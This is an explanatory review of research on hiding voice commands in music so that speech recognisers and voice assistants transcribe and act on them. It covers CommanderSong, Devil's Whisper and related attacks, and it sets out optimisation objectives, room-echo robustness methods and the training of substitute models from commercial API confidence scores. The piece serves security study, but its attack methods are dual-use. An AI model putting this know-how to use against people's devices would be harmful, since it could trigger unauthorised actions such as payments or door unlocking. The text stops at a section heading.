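# Hidden Voice Commands in Music: How Songs Are Used to Trigger Speech Recognition Systems

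## How speech recognisers work and why a song can carry a command

Hidden voice commands in music are instructions embedded in a song so that listeners hear the song while a speech recogniser, the software that turns recorded sound into text, transcribes the instruction. In 2018, researchers in China and the United States broadcast an altered song on an FM frequency from their own small transmitter, and an ordinary radio played it near several smartphones. A person in the room would have heard music. Yuan, Chen and colleagues report in *CommanderSong* (2018) that a voice-typing app on the phones, made by the Chinese company iFLYTEK, transcribed "open the door" every time. The trial tested only transcription and did not involve opening a door.

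The carrier is the ordinary song, and the hidden command is the words that the attacker wants the recogniser to transcribe. The attacker works the command into the carrier to produce the altered song. The perturbation is the sample-by-sample difference between the carrier and the altered song, and most of the research is about keeping it small enough for people to overlook but large enough for a machine to act on.

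### From sound to words

A voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa works in two phases, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) call activation and recognition in *DolphinAttack*. During activation, the device listens only for a wake word ("Alexa", "Hey Siri"). Once it detects one, it passes the sound that follows to a full speech recogniser, usually on the company's servers, and carries out the action that matches the resulting text. An attacker therefore normally has to hide both the wake word and the instruction. Other phrases can also pass the wake-word check. In *Security and Privacy Problems in Voice Assistant Applications*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) recall Siri starting up when somebody nearby said "Are you serious?"

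*Hidden Voice Commands* (Carlini, Mishra and colleagues, 2016) divides the recogniser into four steps, which also fit the systems that researchers attacked in 2018. The first step is a rough clean-up, in which the software filters out frequencies beyond the range of the human voice and drops stretches that are too quiet to contain speech. It does not check whether the remaining sound is speech, so music that is loud enough and in the right frequency range passes through.

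Next the software cuts the sound into frames of about 20 milliseconds, which overlap so that nothing is lost between them. For each frame it computes acoustic features, nearly always Mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a short list of numbers describing which frequencies dominate. CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser, reduces a frame of 410 sound samples to 13 numbers, then adds figures for how fast those numbers are changing, which makes 39. Many different sounds can end up with nearly the same features, so the later steps may treat two recordings alike even though a person can easily tell them apart.

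An acoustic model then estimates which phoneme each frame belongs to. Phonemes are the smallest sounds that make up a word; "Echo" has three. Kaldi, the open-source toolkit that Yuan and colleagues attacked, divides every phoneme into successive states, and a neural network gives each state a probability in each frame. The output is a table with one row per frame and one column per kind of state. Older systems such as Sphinx calculated these probabilities with simpler statistical models, but deep neural networks were in wide use for this by 2012.

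Finally, a language model, which holds statistics on which words tend to follow others, helps to choose the most plausible sentence from the table. A frame that contains a guitar chord gets a row of probabilities like any other frame. If enough rows favour the right phonemes in the right order, the language model helps turn them into the command. According to Yuan and colleagues, most recognisers need only three or four frames per phoneme, while a human listener needs six or more. A command can therefore be too fast for people to follow but still long enough for the software to recognise.

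End-to-end recognisers, such as Mozilla's DeepSpeech, skip the phoneme stage and use a single neural network to convert frames directly to letters. DeepSpeech outputs a set of letter probabilities fifty times a second, then merges repeated letters and deletes blanks to produce the text.

### What counts as an attack, and what counts as success

Adversarial audio is a recording that somebody has changed so that a recogniser produces the wrong text while people notice little or nothing. The attacks on songs are targeted, meaning that the attacker chooses the text in advance. This is much harder than causing just any mistake, and also the only version worth the trouble, since a misspelt word in a transcript gains an attacker very little. Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, write the task as an optimisation problem. With x for the original recording, δ for the perturbation,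 C for the recogniser and t for the target text, it reads:

*make δ as quiet as possible, subject to C(x + δ) = t.*

How an attacker solves this problem depends on what he knows about the recogniser. In a white-box attack, he knows its internals, including the parameters of its neural network. Since every step from sound wave to probability is arithmetic, he can calculate how a tiny change to any sample of the recording would raise or lower the probability of the target text. He then makes many such changes at once and repeats the process until the recogniser produces that text. In a black-box attack, he can only submit recordings and examine the output. The kind of output varies, so the term "black-box" covers quite different situations. Several of the black-box attacks compared in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) relied on a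 numerical score from the recogniser, which gives an attacker much more information than a transcript alone.

Researchers also test their recordings in two ways. In a file test, they feed the altered song directly to the recogniser as data. In an over-the-air test, they play it through a loudspeaker and record it with a microphone, which adds distortion from both devices and noise from the room. The over-the-air test is much harder to pass than it may seem. When Carlini and colleagues first played their white-box commands through a loudspeaker, Sphinx could not transcribe the recordings, even though the important features before and after playing correlated at 0.97. This was partly because the optimisation had produced spikes in the waveform that no loudspeaker membrane can follow.

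Published success rates are hard to compare because researchers measure success differently. Yuan and colleagues use the word success rate, which is the share of a command's words that the recogniser gets right. Zhang and colleagues give the example of "call 1234567890" transcribed as "call 1234567". Eight of the eleven words are correct, or 73% (the paper prints seven of eleven, apparently leaving out "call"), yet the phone would dial a useless number. A fair number of commands can fail this way even when the word success rate is high. At 96% per word, a twelve-word command would be transcribed without error only about 61% of the time if errors were independent. In practice errors probably cluster, which would make the true figure somewhat higher.

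The command success rate is the share of commands for which the attacker can produce at least one working recording. *Devil's Whisper* (Chen, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) reports a rate of 98% for commercial voice assistants. It counts a recording as working if the device carried out the command at least twice in no more than 30 playings, so a recording that failed in 28 of 30 playings could still count.

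The play success rate, the share of individual playings that work, is the most informative figure for predicting what would happen if a given song came on in the kitchen. Carlini and colleagues played a single noise-like recording of "okay google, take a picture" 100 times at half a metre from a microphone, and Sphinx transcribed it correctly 82 times.

### How large the change to the song is

The usual measure of the perturbation is the signal-to-noise ratio, or SNR, in decibels:

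*SNR = 10 log₁₀ (power of the original song / power of the perturbation).*

A higher value means a smaller change. Because the scale is logarithmic, small differences in decibels correspond to large differences in sound. The table converts the highest and lowest averages that Yuan and colleagues report for their commands in each kind of test.

| Test | SNR | Perturbation's power, relative to the song | Perturbation's amplitude, relative to the song |
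|---|---|---|---|
| File, highest | 18.6 dB | 1.4% | 12% |
| File, lowest | 14 dB | 4% | 20% |
| Over the air, highest | 1.7 dB | 68% | 82% |
| Over the air, lowest | 1.3 dB | 74% | 86% |

Yuan and colleagues infer from the file-test values that the change is under 4% and should be too slight to notice. That percentage refers to power. In amplitude, the height of the sound wave, the change is about a fifth of the song, which is not obviously negligible. Going from 14 dB to 1.3 dB in the over-the-air songs multiplies the perturbation's power by more than eighteen, though they describe it as only slightly bigger.

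SNR combines all frequencies and moments into one figure, so it does not account for masking, in which a loud sound can make a quieter one inaudible if the two are close in time and pitch. Two altered songs with the same SNR may therefore sound very different to a listener.

### Earlier attacks and what they lacked

The idea of exploiting the gap between human and machine hearing predates its use in music. In *Cocaine Noodles* (2015), Vaidya, Zhang and colleagues asked whether an attacker could take advantage of the different ways people and software process speech. They converted a spoken command into acoustic features and then back into sound. This keeps the information the recogniser uses but loses much of what a person relies on, so the result sounds like garbled noise. Carlini and colleagues extended the method a year later.

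The 2016 commands, made without knowledge of the internals of Google's recogniser, had mixed results against it on two phones. With background noise playing, the phones correctly interpreted 60% of the garbled commands and 85% of the normal ones. Online workers understood 41% of the garbled recordings and 81% of the normal ones. "Call 911" failed as a hidden command because people understood 94% of the garbled versions, more than they did of the normal speech. The researchers had judged that recording unintelligible, and later suspected that they had misjudged it because they already knew the words.

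The white-box version against Sphinx was much harder for people to understand. Of 377 transcriptions by online workers, only one matched the meaning of the command. When the researchers placed such a command between two normally spoken phrases, only 24% of the workers tried to transcribe it. But people could still hear it. The researchers describe the output in their slides as "noise to humans, but speech to devices", and a burst of strange noise from a loudspeaker is likely to attract attention. The method was also slow. The command about taking a picture took 32 hours to produce, because the sound had to be repeatedly played and re-recorded on one particular loudspeaker. Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), who set out to remove these limits, observe that attacks of this family often depended on close knowledge of one model and on specific microphones and speakers.

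Zhang and colleagues took the opposite route and made the command inaudible. They used the voice signal, m(t), to vary the strength of a tone at a frequency f above 20 kHz, beyond human hearing. The transmitted sound is then

*s(t) = (1 + m(t)) cos(2πft),*

and an ideal microphone system would filter it out entirely. Real microphones are slightly non-linear, so that their output contains a small portion of s² besides s itself. Squaring the expression gives (1 + m)² (1 + cos(4πft)) / 2, and multiplying this out leaves a term in m(t) alone, the voice at its original pitch. The microphone has in effect reconstructed a command that was never audible in the room, and the recogniser treats it as speech.

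This attack worked on nearly all of the 16 device models that Zhang and colleagues tried in 2017, but only at short range. The maximum distance varied from 2 cm on one phone to 175 cm on another, and the main experiments needed a signal generator and a special ultrasonic loudspeaker. A portable version with less than three dollars' worth of added parts reached 27 cm, so the equipment could be inexpensive but had to be close to the device. Zhang and colleagues mention that someone could put such commands into an online video, but they report no trial of this, and the built-in speaker of the phone they used as a transmitter was weak above 20 kHz. Better microphones would prevent the attack, and the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted it well, though not completely.

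Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack on DeepSpeech came closest to the later work on songs. It added a perturbation to an existing recording, and they counted a success only when the transcript matched the target letter for letter. They tried ten target phrases on each of 100 speech clips, and every attempt succeeded.

Carlini and Wagner also made DeepSpeech transcribe phrases of their choice from five-second clips of classical music that contained no speech. The mean distortion was −20 dB for music, against −31 dB for speech. Unlike the SNR described above, these figures compare the loudest peak of the perturbation with the loudest peak of the recording, so −20 dB means a peak one-tenth as high. The 11 dB gap is a factor of about three and a half in amplitude, though Carlini and Wagner call the distortion for music "slightly larger". The paper gives neither the number of music clips nor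 a separate success rate for them, and there was no listening test. It does show that the method can work on a carrier that contains no speech.

Carlini and Wagner report that these recordings worked only as files and lost their effect when played through a loudspeaker and recorded again. Adding even a little random noise to the file also broke them. The recordings could be made to survive such noise, but this made the perturbation about 10 dB larger, and surviving MP3 compression made it about 15 dB larger. This trade-off between robustness and perturbation size explains much of the difference between the file and over-the-air rows in the table.

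### Why songs

One of the two reasons Yuan and colleagues give for using songs as carriers in their attack on Kaldi is that a song is already full of sound and listeners expect odd effects, so they are less likely to notice a perturbation. A small experiment in the same paper supports this. When the researchers built the hidden command on silence instead of a song, the recogniser still picked it up, but the recording sounded much like the spoken command, and any listener would have noticed. The method does not depend on the lyrics. The researchers preferred to avoid songs whose words resemble the command, because hearing "open the door" sung aloud would draw attention to the command.

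The other reason is that people play music themselves, nearly everywhere, on radios, computers and phones. An attacker who uses ultrasound has to carry a transmitter to the victim, but one who uses a song only needs somebody to want to listen to it.

A song is harder to alter unnoticed than a burst of noise because many people know how the song should sound. Every change that makes the command clearer to the recogniser takes the recording further from the original. Yuan and colleagues chose to keep the song closer to the original and accept a somewhat lower recognition rate. They reasoned that "open the door" lasts only about two seconds, so an attacker can repeat it several times in one song and needs only one repetition to be recognised.

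## CommanderSong: a command written into a song for a known recogniser

Yuan and colleagues presented CommanderSong, a white-box attack on Kaldi, in 2018. Because Kaldi is open source, the researchers could study its code, about 540,000 lines, and trace how it turns a recording into text. They used the pre-trained ASpIRE model, released in October 2016. They targeted the acoustic model rather than the language model because it depends more directly on the sound and less on the training texts.

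### Turning a command into a list of labels

The attacker starts with a plain recording of the command, made with a text-to-speech program or by a human speaker. Any recording works if Kaldi transcribes it correctly. For each frame, the attacker takes the number of the most probable column in Kaldi's table of probabilities. Each number, which Kaldi calls a "pdf-id", identifies a sound state, so the spoken command becomes a list with one number per frame.

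Yuan and colleagues illustrate this with the word "Echo", which has the phonemes *eh*, *k* and *oh*. The *eh* starts with label 6383 and continues with 5760, repeated for as long as the vowel lasts. The *k* uses labels 6673 and 3787, and the *oh* uses 5316 and 8335. These numbers are only names for columns. Kaldi should transcribe any sound as "Echo" if it makes these columns score highest in this order, even if the sound is music and nobody has spoken the word.

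The attacker also runs the song through Kaldi and gets a second list, which at first has nothing to do with the command. He then changes the song until the two lists agree as far as possible:

*minimise ‖g(x(t) + δ(t)) − b‖₁ over δ(t), subject to |δ(t)| ≤ l.*

In this objective function, x(t) is the original song, sample by sample, and δ(t) is the perturbation. The function g represents all of Kaldi's processing up to the most probable labels, so g(x(t) + δ(t)) is the list of labels for the altered song. The list b holds the labels of the spoken command. The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute frame-by-frame differences between the two lists, which is zero when they match exactly. The limit l is the largest change allowed to any one sample.

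White-box access lets the attacker search for a good δ(t) by gradient descent, making small adjustments to every sample repeatedly until the total stops falling. A frame of guitar where the *eh* should be must end up with 5760 as its most probable label.

Taken literally, the formula does not suit gradient descent. A tiny change to the song usually leaves the top label of a frame unchanged, so there is no slope to follow. The subtraction also treats label 5761 as closer to 5760 than label 12 is, although the numbering does not reflect similarity in sound. The calculation presumably used the probabilities from which the labels are chosen. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues, 2018) describes such a version for Kaldi. It measures how far Kaldi's probabilities are from the desired ones and reduces that distance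 step by step.

Yuan and colleagues cap the perturbation and get as close to the command's labels as they can, whereas Carlini and Wagner had fixed the transcript and minimised the perturbation. The match need not be perfect, because many different lists of labels produce the same text. A weakness of the cap is that it is the same throughout the song, so it allows as large a change in a quiet passage as in a loud chorus, where masking would hide the change much better. Schönherr and colleagues addressed this by steering the perturbation towards times and frequencies at which the carrier masks it.

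Yuan and colleagues also reduced the damage to the song by shortening the list b. Slow speech repeats the same label over many more frames than Kaldi needs. The *eh* in the example takes up about ten frames, more than half of them surplus. Deleting such repeats shortens the stretch of music the attacker has to alter.

### Altered songs given to Kaldi as files

For the file test, Yuan and colleagues downloaded 26 songs from pop, rock, rap and soft music and chose twelve commands. Nine began with "Okay Google" and three with "Echo", so the wake word had to be hidden too. They produced more than 200 altered songs and report a success rate of 100%, meaning that Kaldi transcribed every word of each command correctly.

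It is not entirely clear how many attempts this figure is based on. Yuan and colleagues write that they put each command into each song, which would give 312 altered songs. But their listener survey covered 20 songs made for the file test and six made for the over-the-air test. Twenty songs with twelve commands each would make 240, which fits "more than 200" better. If they did attempt all 312 and dropped the ones that failed, the true success rate would be lower than 100%.

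The average SNR per command ranged from 14 dB for "Okay Google, clear notification" to 18.6 dB for "Okay Google, restart phone now". Longer commands did not need a noticeably larger perturbation. A twelve-word command to call a phone number averaged 14.8 dB and a ten-word instruction to make a credit card payment averaged 15.8 dB, both better than the 14 dB of the four-word command. This is plausible because a longer command spreads over more of the song, so no single moment has to change more.

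Each altered song took between one and two hours to make on a server with one graphics processor. Commands containing "GPS" or "airplane" took longer, which the researchers attributed to these words being rare in the model's training data. The noise-like commands of 2016 had taken much longer to produce. Schönherr and colleagues later needed less than two minutes for a ten-second recording on a six-core desktop processor.

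Schönherr and colleagues also compared the size of the perturbations. They report an SNR of 15.32 dB for CommanderSong and 15.88 to 21.76 dB for their own altered recordings, and conclude that their method adds less noise in every setting. The lower end of that range is a doubtful improvement, since the twelve averages in Yuan and colleagues' table have a mean of about 15.85 dB. At the upper end, which they reached by taking masking into account, the perturbation has about half the amplitude of CommanderSong's. The two groups used different carriers and commands, so the comparison is rough.

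### Why the files fail through a loudspeaker

An altered song that works perfectly as a file typically stops working when somebody plays it aloud. Gradient descent stops once the right labels score highest, even if their lead is small, so a small disturbance can change the ranking. Yuan and colleagues mainly blamed the loudspeaker's electronic noise and distortion in the receiving device. They considered background noise less important in a home or office, and argued that in a noisy restaurant even a normally spoken command might fail.

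Their first solution was to include the noise in the calculation. They played several songs through their loudspeaker in a very quiet room, recorded them, lined up each recording with the original and subtracted one from the other. Playing silence would not have worked, because the noise a loudspeaker makes can depend on the frequencies it is playing. They therefore chose songs that cover a wide range of frequencies. With n(t) for the captured noise and μ(t) for the perturbation, the objective becomes:

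*minimise ‖g(x(t) + μ(t) + n(t)) − b‖₁ over μ(t).*

The attacker adds the noise only during optimisation. When he plays x(t) + μ(t), the real equipment supplies it. But each loudspeaker and microphone has its own noise, so a song made this way may work only with the devices on which the attacker recorded the noise. Yuan and colleagues point out in their conference slides that he needs access to both the loudspeaker and the receiver, which makes the method unsuitable for reaching strangers through a song.

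They therefore replaced the captured noise with random numbers between −N and N, which do not imitate any particular device. The command's labels must remain the most probable even with this noise added, so gradient descent has to raise their probabilities further above those of the alternatives. That margin also protects the command against disturbances the attacker did not foresee. A larger N produces a larger margin but requires the attacker to change the song more.

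Random noise is a crude model of what happens in a room, however. In *Imperio*, Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2019) treat playback mainly as a matter of echo. The microphone picks up the direct sound together with many delayed and weakened copies reflected from walls and furniture. If h is the room impulse response, the recording that a very short click would leave in that room, then the recorded sound is

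*x_h(n) = Σ x(m) · h(n − m),*

where the sum runs over the current sample and the earlier ones whose echoes have not yet died away. Each recorded sample is therefore a weighted mixture of many samples of the song. Random noise has no connection with the music, but an echo is made of the music itself and smears one phoneme state into the next. Noise added during optimisation protects against this only indirectly, by increasing the margin.

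Later researchers simulated the echo directly. *Imperio* draws rooms at random, varying their dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and how long the sound takes to die away, and looks for a perturbation that works on average across them. *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) also uses a room simulator with many different impulse responses. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) combines random noise, the method used in 2018, with room responses and small shifts in time. It includes the shifts because a recording rarely starts at exactly the same sample as the file, so the recogniser cuts it into slightly different frames.

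### Altered songs played through the air

Yuan and colleagues knew of no commercial voice-controlled device that ran on Kaldi, so they recorded the altered songs with an iPhone 6S and passed the recordings to Kaldi instead. They played the songs in a 16-by-8-metre meeting room and recorded them from 1.5 metres away. They tested two of the twelve commands on three loudspeakers: a small portable JBL speaker, an ASUS laptop and a SENMATE public-address set.

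The success rates are word success rates, so the last column of the table converts them into the average number of words Kaldi got wrong.

| Command | Loudspeaker | Words recognised | SNR | Words wrong per playing, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card payment (10 words) | JBL | 90% | 1.7 dB | 1.0 |
| | ASUS laptop | 82% | 1.7 dB | 1.8 |
| | SENMATE | 72% | 1.7 dB | 2.8 |
| Call a phone number (12 words) | JBL | 96% | 1.3 dB | 0.5 |
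| | ASUS laptop | 60% | 1.3 dB | 4.8 |
| | SENMATE | 70% | 1.3 dB | 3.6 |

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the JBL loudspeaker did best because of its sound quality. But the ranking of the other two devices depended on the command, so sound quality cannot fully explain the results. With nearly five of twelve words wrong on average, the laptop would hardly ever have made a phone dial the right number. The attack could be much more useful at the JBL loudspeaker's 96%, depending on how the errors are distributed.

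In one series of ten playings of the phone-number command, Kaldi transcribed the command perfectly eight times. In one of the other two transcripts, the only mistake was "decay Google" for "Okay Google". In the other, "call" became "called cupid" and one digit became "when". Kaldi therefore got 117 of 120 words right, or 97.5%, but only 80% of the playings gave the full command. Even a single wrong word, as in "decay Google", could stop an assistant from activating.

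The substitute device also left out several obstacles that an attack on a real assistant would face. Kaldi transcribed a finished recording, whereas an assistant first has to detect its wake word in live sound. Yuan and colleagues also note that most voice-controlled devices remove background sound before recognition. The test therefore covered the loudspeaker, the microphone and the recogniser, but not a complete assistant. Kaldi may have been closer to commercial products than Yuan and colleagues thought. In 2018, Schönherr and colleagues analysed part of the firmware of an Amazon Echo and found signs that it used Kaldi internally. Even so, the Echo did not necessarily run the ASpIRE model, and a white-box attack is fitted to one particular model.

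Schönherr and colleagues object that the over-the-air attack depends heavily on the loudspeaker and recording device, because the attacker has to adjust it to both. This is true of the version with captured noise. The random-noise version worked to some degree on three quite different loudspeakers, but the tests with Kaldi used only one microphone, one room and one distance. Their criticism in *Imperio* is harder to answer. They write that the attack is difficult to reproduce systematically, with a proven success rate, in another environment.

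### The price of working through the air

The SNR was much lower over the air than in the file test, including for the two commands used in both. For the phone-number command, it fell from 14.8 to 1.3 dB, so the perturbation had about 22 times as much power relative to the song, or nearly five times the amplitude. For the credit card command, it fell from 15.8 to 1.7 dB, a factor of about 26 in power and five in amplitude. The two tests may not have used the same songs, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. In the researchers' survey, many more listeners noticed something odd about the over-the-air songs than about the file-test songs.

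Yuan and colleagues examined this trade-off by varying the strength of the random noise. With stronger noise, the success rate rose, the altered song became less like the original, and its acoustic features moved closer to those of the spoken command. They expect that people would also recognise the command if the noise were increased far enough. At an SNR of 4 dB, the success rate reached 88%, and the features of the altered song still had a 90% correlation with those of the original. They take this as a sign of high similarity, but the correlation is weak evidence about how the song sounds, because the features a recogniser uses discard much of what people hear.

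A better model of the room can reduce the noise that an over-the-air attack adds to the song. In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) hid "open the door" for DeepSpeech in four seconds of Owl City's "To the Sky", one of the songs Yuan and colleagues used. During optimisation they simulated echoes with impulse responses from a collection of 615, added random noise and confined the perturbation to frequencies that loudspeakers and microphones handle well. They played the result through a JBL loudspeaker half a metre from a microphone. DeepSpeech transcribed the whole phrase correctly in all ten playings, at an SNR of 13.4 dB, almost as high as in the CommanderSong file test.

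The conditions were easier in some respects, since the phrase had three words instead of ten or twelve and the microphone was three times closer. The result also varied greatly with the phrase and the carrier. "ok google" needed a perturbation at 2.6 dB in the same song and at 0.2 dB in a Bach cello suite, and the latter is worse than anything in the CommanderSong tests. For each combination, Yakura and Sakuma spent more than 18 hours playing 500 intermediate versions ten times each, then chose the one with the smallest perturbation among those that always worked. *Imperio* criticises this need for access to the room, since a version selected in one room may fail in another. Even so, the 13.4 dB result shows that an over-the-air attack does not always have to change a song as much as CommanderSong did.

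### What the song contributes

Yuan and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether the song helps to form the command as well as distracting the listener. The first was the trial with a silent carrier, made with the over-the-air method, in which the recording worked but sounded much like the spoken command. In the second, they subtracted the original song from an altered version and tested the perturbation by itself. The recogniser never recognised the command in several attempts.

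CommanderSong infers that sounds already in the song, perhaps phonemes or smaller units, combine with the perturbation to form the phonemes of the command. If so, a perturbation added to silence has to contain the whole command, which makes it sound like speech. A perturbation made for a song contains only the missing parts, so it fails without the song.

Both results fit this explanation, but the second, the failure of the perturbation by itself, would be likely under other explanations too. Gradient descent fits the perturbation to one song, and the perturbation may work partly by weakening sounds in that song that would lead Kaldi to the wrong labels. Played alone, it has no such sounds to weaken and may not resemble speech to a recogniser. Also, because the software takes the logarithm of the energy at each frequency, the acoustic features of an altered song are not simply those of the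 song plus those of the perturbation. The second result therefore shows that the perturbation depends on the song, but not that the song supplies pieces of phonemes.

The silent-carrier result could also have a simpler explanation, which is that the perturbation contains a complete spoken command that loud music masks. But Kaldi should then have recognised the perturbation alone in the second experiment, and it did not. A listening test by Schönherr and colleagues also counts against this explanation. Among other recordings, 22 people heard the differences between altered and original speech recordings, and none could make out any speech in them. However, those perturbations were made for audio files and were much quieter than the ones in the over-the-air songs, where the features move towards the spoken command as the noise grows.

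The best support for the inference comes from an experiment on timing, also by Schönherr and colleagues. If the carrier contributed nothing to the command, it should hardly matter where in the carrier each phoneme falls. They first spread the command's labels evenly over the carrier, then used Kaldi to find the timing at which the command best fitted the sounds already there. This reduced the word error rate, which counts inserted, wrong and missing words, from 64% to 36%. Their measure of how far the perturbation exceeds the threshold of hearing also fell, from 7.04 to 5.49 dB.

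That experiment used speech recordings as carriers, which are full of phonemes that an attacker could reuse. Music may offer fewer, but when Schönherr and colleagues compared the two, the audible part of the perturbation was smaller for music (3.39 dB, against 5.49 dB for speech in the same setting). They recommend carriers without speech, such as music or birdsong, because an attacker using speech has to obscure the original words as well as add new ones. A carrier can therefore help either by containing useful sounds or by containing few sounds that compete with the command. Carlini and Wagner, however, had found that music needed a larger perturbation than speech for DeepSpeech, although they measured only the perturbation's loudest peak and ignored masking.

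Yuan and colleagues are therefore probably right to infer that the song and the perturbation produce the labels together. The more specific claim, that the song provides ready-made parts of phonemes, would need a test on music itself. One could place the same command at different points in one song and check whether the perturbation is smaller where the music already resembles the command.

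## Devil's Whisper: altered songs played to commercial voice assistants

CommanderSong hid commands for Kaldi, whose code and parameters anyone can download. In July 2019, Chen and colleagues tested whether songs made the same way also worked on products whose internals are secret. They played the songs to Google Assistant and Microsoft's Cortana app on a phone, a Google Home Mini speaker and a first-generation Amazon Echo, using eight commands and playing each ten times. None of the 80 playings triggered its command, while the same commands in plain synthetic speech worked all 80 times.

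A few of the songs partly worked. Google's devices sometimes recognised "Hey Google" and woke, and occasionally an assistant that was already awake recognised a fragment of the command, but not enough to carry it out. This partial transfer is consistent with the 2018 trial in which the iFLYTEK app transcribed a song made for Kaldi.

### Learning from the target's answers

Chen and colleagues first tried to improve transfer while keeping Kaldi as the only model. They added momentum to the gradient descent, so that each adjustment to the song also followed the directions of previous adjustments. Earlier work on image recognition had found that momentum steadies the descent and produces examples that transfer more often. With this change, the number of commands that worked on the devices rose from 0 to 13 out of 50.

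Two recognisers can agree on nearly all ordinary speech and still have different decision boundaries between words. A song that gradient descent has pushed across Kaldi's boundary may therefore not cross Google's. To locate Google's boundary, an attacker needs information from Google's recogniser.

Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM each sold access to a public speech service that transcribed a developer's recording and returned a confidence score, which estimates how likely the transcript is to be right. Chen and colleagues assumed that a company's speech service and voice assistant use the same recogniser or similar ones, so that they could query the service and then attack the assistant. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* lists the confidence score as the information the attack requires.

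With these answers, Chen and colleagues trained a substitute, a small model on their own computers that behaves like the target for a few phrases. They chose only ten commands per target, because copying a whole commercial recogniser would have been practically impossible and an attacker needs only a handful. They had 14 synthetic voices speak the commands, varied the speed, added noise and sent the clips to the service. The substitute learned from the clips that the service still transcribed correctly. These clips are characteristic of the target because another recogniser may fail on the same distortions.

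About 1,500 queries to Google yielded 4.6 hours of training material. Chen and colleagues added about seven hours of ordinary speech, because a model trained only on ten commands would be too narrow to be useful. In a test against Microsoft's service, a substitute model trained with one hour of ordinary speech produced working songs for eight of ten commands, and models trained with three hours or more did so for all ten.

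The attack then alternates between the two models. It uses Kaldi's large model to alter the song so that it roughly matches the command, then uses the substitute to adjust the result towards the target. If no version works on the service, the song goes back to Kaldi for another round. Chen and colleagues tracked how Amazon's service transcribed one song as it was altered to carry the command "clear notification". After the rounds with both models, the service transcribed it as "I don't". As the attack continued to adjust the song with the substitute, the transcript became "notification" and later "clear notification".

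### Why neither model was enough

Chen and colleagues tested simpler versions of the attack against Google's voice-command service and the two Google devices. The table compares them with the full method.

| Method | Google's command service | Google Assistant | Google Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaldi's model alone | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Substitute alone, trained on 5,100 queries | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
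| Kaldi and a second general model, without Google's answers | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Kaldi and the substitute | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The second row shows that more queries did not make up for the missing large model. That substitute was trained on nearly 24 hours of material from Google, about five times as much as the one in the full method, but its songs worked only for "turn off the light", and only on the service. Chen and colleagues contrast this with image recognition, where an earlier attack of the same kind transferred more than 90% of the time with 800 queries. A speech recogniser processes a sequence of sounds in several stages, so a small copy reproduces less of its behaviour.

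In the third row, the attack still alternated between two models, but neither had learned anything from Google, so alternation alone does not explain the full method's success. Four commands are a small sample, but if each had a 90% chance of working, the chance of only one or none working would be less than 1%.

In the table's first row, songs made with Kaldi alone failed completely on Google's command service but worked for four commands on each Google device. They also worked for all ten commands on another model Google's service offered, for recorded phone calls. The devices may therefore have resembled the command service less closely than Chen and colleagues assumed, although the full method still worked on the devices.

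### The speech services, and Amazon's exception

When submitted as audio files, the altered songs worked for all ten commands on Google's two models, Microsoft's service and IBM's service, but for only four of the ten on Amazon Transcribe. Average SNRs ranged from 9.4 to 13.4 dB, somewhat lower than in the CommanderSong file test.

*Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* reports that the attack succeeds with only about 50% of files. The difference from Chen and colleagues' result is probably due to what each group counted. Chen and colleagues count a command as successful if at least one song works for it. In their later trial with 100 chart songs, only 56 to 60 could carry any given command.

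Amazon Transcribe failed to recognise some of the plain synthetic recordings, particularly the word "Echo", while the Echo speaker always recognised them. Chen and colleagues suggest that the speaker uses a different model from the service, or that Amazon had set a lower threshold for recognising commands on the speaker. They accepted clips with any confidence score for the Amazon substitute model, but still got the smallest of the four collections, at 3.1 hours.

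They therefore tried the songs directly on the Echo, including ones that had failed on the service, and found a working song for all ten commands. This result complicates the explanation of why the attack works. The Amazon substitute imitated Transcribe, so it should have helped less if Transcribe and the Echo really differ. But Kaldi alone had failed on the Echo, so the second model contributed something. A low threshold could explain this, since the songs would then need to match the command only roughly. Chen and colleagues could have usefully checked this by alternating two general models without Amazon's answers, but they ran that test only against Google.

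### The devices in October 2019

Chen and colleagues ran the main tests in two meeting rooms of about 12 and 20 square metres. An attack succeeded if the device responded to the song as it would to the same command from a person. Since IBM had no voice assistant, they simulated one by playing each song, recording it on a phone and sending the recording to IBM's speech service. The ten IBM phrases were ordinary sentences such as "Education is provided by schools", with no wake word.

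The fourth and fifth columns of the table come from adding up the results for individual commands, each tested with one song played 30 times.

| Target | Commands, Kaldi alone | Commands, both models | Playings that worked | Commands that worked in at least 10 of 30 playings | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 4 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 40% | 6 | 9.0 dB |
| Google Home Mini | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 69% (nine songs) | 8 | 8.8 dB |
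| Microsoft Cortana | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 49% | 7 | 10.6 dB |
| Amazon Echo | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 59% | 9 | 12.1 dB |
| IBM, simulated | 3 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 53% | 8 | 7.9 dB |

Of the 50 commands, 49 worked, compared with 13 using Kaldi alone. The only failure was setting an alarm on the Google Home. Excluding IBM, where there was no assistant to activate, 39 of 40 worked, so the published 98% success rate does not depend on the simulation. Successful commands included "Echo, open my door" and "Okay Google, navigate to my home".

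These songs also differed less from the originals than CommanderSong's over-the-air songs. On the averages in the table, the perturbation had 25% to 40% of the song's amplitude, compared with more than 80% in the 2018 tests. The comparison slightly favours the newer attack, because its commands were mostly shorter and the loudspeaker was closer to the microphone. The improvement is still notable, given that nobody outside the companies could inspect the recognisers. In the accompanying survey, no listener recognised a command on first hearing.

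### What "working" meant

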